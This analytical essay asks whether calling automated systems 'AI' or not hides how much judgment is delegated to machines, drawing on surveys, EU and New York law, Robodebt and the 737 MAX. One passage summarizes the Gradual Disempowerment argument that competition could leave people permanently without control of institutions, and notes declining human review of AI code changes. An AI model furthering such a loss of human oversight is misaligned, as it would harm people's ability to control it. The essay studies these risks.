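| Programming | Programmers, with a colleague reading each change | Advice in Anthropic's stated procedure. At the company He and colleagues studied, often a default, and for about a third of changes no review by a second person. | AI, coding agents |

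## Whether renaming hides the transfer of judgment

Of these four kinds of decision, only programming is regularly called "AI", so if the public is watching for AI, it may be watching the wrong systems.

The argument that the AI effect hides the transfer of judgment to machines rests on three claims: people stop calling a machine AI once it does its job reliably, public attention and regulation follow the name, and society therefore overlooks decisions it delegated long ago and underestimates how much it has delegated. The first two claims can be true without the third, because people might keep track of automated decisions without calling them AI.

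### Counting by name and counting by who decides

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year about applications for housing support. A scoring rule its staff wrote decades ago settles 60,000, a model trained on past cases settles 5,000, and people decide the other 35,000. If a decision counts as the machine's when it takes effect before anyone looks at the case, machines make 65 percent of the decisions. If the agency calls only the model AI and reports only AI decisions, the figure is 5 percent.

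| What happens next | Share by name | Share by who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 65% |
| The agency renames its learned model "smart routing" | 0% | 65% |
| The agency starts calling its scoring rule "AI" | 65% | 65% |
| Staff take back 20,000 decisions from the scoring rule | 5% | 45% |
| The learned model takes 20,000 decisions from staff | 25% | 85% |
| A learned model replaces the scoring rule | 65% | 65% |

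Renaming changes only the share of decisions attributed to AI by name. That share also does not reflect the one case in which people regain control of a fifth of the decisions.

The share by who decides also misses a change in the last row, where no decision passes from a person to a machine, but the agency's staff chose the old rule and nobody chose the new one. A count by technique is still useful to someone who worries about decisions that officials can't explain, because it shows how many come from learned models, though it doesn't measure how much judgment people have handed over.

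### Whether reliable machines lose the name

The history of the label supports this claim only in part. Expert systems came to be called "business rules" once companies relied on them, but speech recognition and translation software regained the name "AI" after 2012. Since 2022 companies have had a strong reason to use the name too freely, and a few have applied it to work people were doing by hand. During a boom like this one, a count of systems called AI is more likely to include ordinary software than to leave it out.

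Many of these automated decisions were also never called AI. Lenders were using credit scores by the 1960s, and people generally called them scores, so no renaming hid them. The argument would be stronger if it said that people overlook automated decisions that they do not call AI, whether or not they once did.

People may also have come to associate "AI" with fewer technologies while the term spread in advertising. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent. Only 3 percent named search engines. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" may overlook the program that set their credit limit.

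But the same survey gives a reason to doubt that most people equate AI with chatbots. Thirty-six percent said they interact with AI at least several times a day, while *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16 percent use chatbots that often. If people answered consistently, at least a fifth of adults counted something besides chatbots as AI.

### Whether people notice AI in ordinary products

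The best-known evidence that people use AI without knowing it comes from Gallup (2025), which surveyed 3,975 American adults in late 2024. In the survey, 36 percent said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99 percent had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as having AI. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans do not know that they use AI.

That conclusion depends on which products count. The list included navigation apps, social media, virtual assistants, streaming services and weather apps. According to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025), Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone who checks the forecast on a phone might reasonably say they are not using AI. Someone might also know that Instagram uses AI to choose posts and still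 not think of it as an AI product.

People can also use a product with AI in it without handing over a decision. A weather app decides nothing for its users, whereas a social media feed chooses what they see, as newspaper editors used to do for their readers. Gallup's six products include both kinds, so the 64 percent who did not report using AI cannot be taken as the share who overlooked a delegated judgment.

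The Gallup survey also cannot show that people had stopped calling these products AI. That would require asking the same question about the same products over several years. Gallup asked only once, and many respondents may never have thought of a navigation app as AI.

An earlier quiz tested knowledge more directly. For Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, 11,004 American adults answered six multiple-choice questions in December 2022. Each question listed four options, one of which used AI, plus "not sure." Respondents averaged 3.7 correct answers, and 30 percent got all six right.

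| Use of AI | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognize faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email spam filters | 51% |

Some of the 51 percent who identified the spam filter must have guessed. If everyone who didn't know the answer had picked an option at random, a quarter of them would have been right, and about 35 percent of respondents would have known it ((0.51 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.35). Many probably chose "not sure" instead, so the true share is between 35 and 51 percent.

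Spam filters are old, reliable and boring, so their place at the bottom fits the AI effect, but visibility explains it at least as well as age does. Online shops have recommended products for about as long, and 64 percent recognized those recommendations as AI. Customers see a shop's recommendations, while a spam filter works by keeping messages out of sight.

People aren't especially good at noticing even AI that everyone calls AI, though they should be if attention follows the name. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10 percent of adults were not sure whether they had read an AI summary at the top of a page of search results. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people use chatbots more than they expect to.

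In one of three studies by Yu and colleagues, participants completed four short tasks each and could use a chatbot for any of them. A second group saw the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with an AI model. The second group chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks, but the first group used it for 47 percent. For the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. On five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, almost nobody in the second group chose AI, yet between 21 and 54 percent of the first group used it.

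The two groups were different people, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged their own behavior. The prediction question also asked what people would *prefer*, and someone can prefer to do a sum alone but still take the easier option when a chatbot is open on the screen. Still, the gap is large, and the name cannot have caused it, because participants knew that the chatbot was AI. In a further study, people who were required to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 percent for people who had started without it. Habit may keep people from noticing some of what they delegate, even when the tool is called AI.

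### What counts as an AI system in European law

A name can matter most in law, because a regulator needs a definition to know which systems a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

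The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how to apply this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning, but companies and regulators will probably rely on them.

| System | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learned from labeled emails | Yes | It learned from data |
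| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula | No | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method faster |
| Forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average | No | A basic statistical rule can do the same |

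The chess program in the table works much as Shannon proposed in 1950. Before the 1997 match, Richard Korf wrote that if any technique deserves to be called AI, this one does. The Commission has now taken the opposite view because such programs don't learn. Anyone could have given that reason in 1997, so this is not quite a case of withdrawing credit because a machine won.

The line between the chess program and the expert system is harder to defend. People wrote the rules of both, and neither learns from data. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and a chess program is mostly search. A lawyer could argue either way about many systems in between. The agency's scoring rule, for example, looks like an expert system if one stresses the knowledge behind it, and like basic data processing if one stresses the fixed arithmetic.

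In one sentence of the guidelines, the Commission suggests deciding whether a system does no more than "basic data processing" by asking whether people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". By this test, a technique could fall outside the definition partly because it has become familiar, which comes close to making the AI effect part of the law. But the test is only an indication, and it appears in a passage about methods for mathematical optimization. The Commission also counts spam filters and medical expert systems as AI, although both are old.

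The same passage describes linear and logistic regression, both ordinary statistical methods, as "traditional, well established". Many traditional credit scores rest on logistic regression. The passage's wording is awkward and may exclude only systems that speed up such methods, but a lender using one of these scores could cite it to argue that the Act does not apply.

The Commission has not changed its position on chess. It approved the content of the guidelines in February 2025, and Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025) listed simple chess programs among the exclusions. The version formally adopted that July still excluded them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU did not change the definition's wording when it amended the AI Act in July 2026.

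The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that evaluate people's credit or eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" falls under the Act. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products.

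The definition of an AI system would probably exclude a program like Robodebt's, because dividing a year's income by 26 is a rule that people wrote. The high-risk rules would then not apply to it, although reclaiming benefits was all that Robodebt did. The European Commission lists systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits as high-risk. The rules would apply to a learned model that only flagged suspicious applications for an official to examine.

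Renaming does not cause this gap, because the Act's definition depends on how a system works. A company can't escape the Act by renaming its product, and calling a spreadsheet "AI-powered" does not bring it under the Act. In the housing example, the Act would probably cover the 5,000 decisions and might miss the 60,000, whatever the agency called either system.

Some decisions also fall outside the strictest rules even though the systems that make them are still called AI. The Commission gives fraud detection as an example of AI based on machine learning, but the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit. The Act therefore gives less protection to a bank customer whose payment an AI system blocks as suspected fraud than to one whose loan application an AI system scores.

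### New York's hiring law and federal lists

New York City uses a broader definition in its law on automated hiring tools, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers computation derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, must publish a summary of the audit and must tell applicants about the tool. A simple statistical score would qualify, so avoiding the word "AI" would do little to exempt an employer from these requirements.

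Employers could also avoid the law by limiting the score's role in the decision. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The score has to be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. The law does not cover an employer who gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 40 percent and references 20 percent.

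*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators later searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because some presumably had no such tool and others could decide for themselves that the law did not cover theirs.

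If the employers with unpublished audits used such tools, a claim about the person's role kept the decisions out of public view, without any dispute over what to call the machine. The Commission seems to have anticipated this problem. Under its 2026 draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The provider may still claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application or summarizing a medical report that an official must then review.

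Government lists of AI give another partial count. An executive order of December 2020 required most US federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. It left out AI in national security systems and in common commercial products such as word processors and map navigation. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in 2024 also excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", but did not let agencies omit a system merely because it was technically simple. An agency would therefore have to list a learned model with three inputs, but not a hand-written rule with 500 conditions.

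Agencies' lists of AI uses are useful, but they are a poor guide to how much judgment agencies have handed over, partly because they count uses instead of decisions. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses for 2024. A system that settles a million claims a year and a trial that summarizes a few emails each count as one use.

### Rules that follow the function

The claim that regulation follows the name is weakest in the fields where automated decisions are oldest. US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, whether a manager, a table of points or a neural network made the decision. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of "models". It covered any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, even if some of the inputs are expert judgments. The agency's scoring rule would fit that description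 if a bank used it to estimate who will repay.

European data protection law also depends on what a system does. In general, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whom to accept. A lender therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the score. In Europe, Robodebt would have had to satisfy this law even if the AI Act did not cover it.

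Aviation regulators set requirements for software according to how much harm its failure could cause. But a rule based on what software does can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The airplane's MCAS software pushed the nose down in certain situations, a decision pilots otherwise make. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing expanded the software's authority during development and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

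MCAS is one of the clearest cases of a hidden transfer of judgment, and the AI effect had nothing to do with it. Boeing left an explanation of the program out of the pilots' manuals, so many pilots did not know it existed under any name. The Federal Aviation Administration had authority over the software, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the safety analysis, and the agency's managers overruled its own engineers. Anyone who applied the rules by function would have found nothing missing from the definition.

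Whether a system is called AI matters most under new rules that governments have written specifically for AI. It matters less in credit, aviation and personal data, where lawmakers based the rules on the decision or the danger. Reformers who want rules that renaming can't affect already have examples to copy, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions in government, which covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

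### Awareness and control

Even if everyone used the right names, people might not regain control of decisions. The name "Robodebt" makes the automation obvious, and journalists used it from early in the scheme, yet the government kept the scheme going for almost three more years. Public awareness alone did not end it, though the nickname may have helped bring about the court cases that did.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why awareness might not help. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these people's work more cheaply, the institutions have less reason to respond to them. A company or country that refuses to use AI may lose to one that does, so each may keep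 replacing people even if all would prefer to stop.

The loss in one area can also worsen the loss in another. If more wealth comes from machines, for example, their owners can use it to influence laws, and those laws may then make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people permanently unable to influence their own societies, even if no AI deliberately seizes power.

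*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why small transfers of judgment might matter when combined. If it is right, competition would drive these transfers even if every system were called by its proper name. The paper is an argument about the future, and it doesn't measure how many decisions people have already handed over or test whether names affect what they notice. It suggests tracking AI's share of the economy, among other measures. That would be useful, but the result would depend on which systems were labeled AI, as the agency's 5 percent does, unless the count also included older automation.

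Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more hopeful view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organizations, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, it may be harmless to stop noticing a technology. Few people think about the controller that decides which elevator to send, and they have lost nothing important by leaving that decision to it.

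This is a fair reply to anyone who treats forgetting as a harm in itself. But whether people are in control is partly an empirical question. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, supervising AI became a larger part of the job, yet people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes. The company kept good records of this, so its managers could decide whether it was acceptable.

Barkett and colleagues describe how such a decline can become acceptable without anyone deciding that it should. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more normal and the next launch was easier to approve. By *Challenger*'s last flight, the engineers who wanted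 to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

The same thing could happen to review of a machine's decisions. Suppose a manager requires a person to check every case, a busy team skips a few, and no problem appears. The team then seems to have a reason to skip more, though the absence of visible problems is weak evidence if errors take a year to surface or the people harmed don't complain.

Normalization of deviance is similar to renormalization, but it requires a standard that people break. A company that never promised to review loan decisions can't drift away from that promise, and its customers may forget that loan officers existed. Written standards therefore have a practical advantage, because someone can later compare what happened with the standard.

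Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to the safety procedures of AI companies, not to delegated decisions in general. They chose three famous disasters because the records are good, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Organizations that drifted without harm, or corrected themselves, seldom get a public inquiry. Names also didn't matter in their cases. NASA's engineers knew what the seals were called and had documented the erosion.

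### Testing the causal link

Neither Gallup nor Pew changed a system's name while keeping everything else the same, so their surveys can't show that people overlook a decision *because* they no longer call the machine AI. In their experiment, Yu and colleagues told people about the AI from the start.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) used different terms to describe automated decision-making systems to participants in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* They found that the term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. But the researchers told participants about the system, so the experiment could not test whether a different name would have kept them from noticing it.

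A direct test could be quite simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to list either every decision that AI had made about them in the past year or every decision that a computer had made about them without a person. Both groups would then tick the decisions they had experienced on the same checklist, with items such as a credit limit, a blocked payment and a deleted post. If the AI group had listed a smaller share of the decisions they ticked than the other group had, the word "AI" would have made them overlook some. To find out whether *renaming* did this, the researchers would also need systems that some people know by an older AI label and others only by a new one.

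The US government's switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" may provide a cruder test. A pollster could ask matched groups how many government decisions each name brings to mind. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the new name suggests something far more advanced than the software it covers, and that alone might lead people to report fewer decisions.

### Measures that do not depend on the name

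An organization can measure how much judgment it has handed over without deciding what AI is. The simplest measure is the share of decisions that take effect before a person looks at the case. For the housing agency, that share is 65 percent. The EU's database of content moderation decisions already provides something similar, as long as the platforms report honestly and consistently.

This measure still counts a decision as a person's if someone merely clicks "approve". The time spent on each decision is a useful check. A reviewer who approves 480 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends an average of one minute on each, including breaks. If each application is twenty pages long, the reviewer is probably not deciding much. Some decisions do take only a minute, so an agency would have to compare the time spent with what a careful reviewer needs for the same kind of case.

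An agency can also estimate how many machine errors people catch. Suppose it re-examines 400 of its 65,000 automated decisions at random, and experts judge 20 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 5 percent, or about 3,250 decisions a year, though with that sample size the true number is probably between about 1,900 and 4,600. If applicants had 300 decisions overturned on appeal, the appeals would be correcting roughly one error in eleven. An official who looked only at appeals would have put the error rate below half a percent.

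The experts need to re-examine the cases without knowing what the machine decided, or they may defer to it. They should also re-examine some of the 35,000 decisions that people made. If 10 percent of those turned out to be wrong, the agency would have a good reason to give the machine more decisions, at least in the kinds of cases it already handles.

Another measure is whether people could take the decisions back. If a caseworker can handle 2,500 applications a year, the agency needs 14 caseworkers for its 35,000 human decisions and 40 to make all 100,000. An agency with only 14 could not run for long without its machines, whatever human control its procedures require. It would have to hire and train 26 more people, and after enough years there might be nobody left to train them. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably consider this shortfall more important than the 65 percent, because it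 shows how hard the transfer would be to reverse.

None of these figures reflects what is at stake in the decisions. In the total, a program that settles 60,000 requests for a replacement form would look twelve times as important as one that settles 5,000 evictions. An agency that wanted the public to understand its figures would have to publish them separately for each kind of decision and name the decision before the technology.
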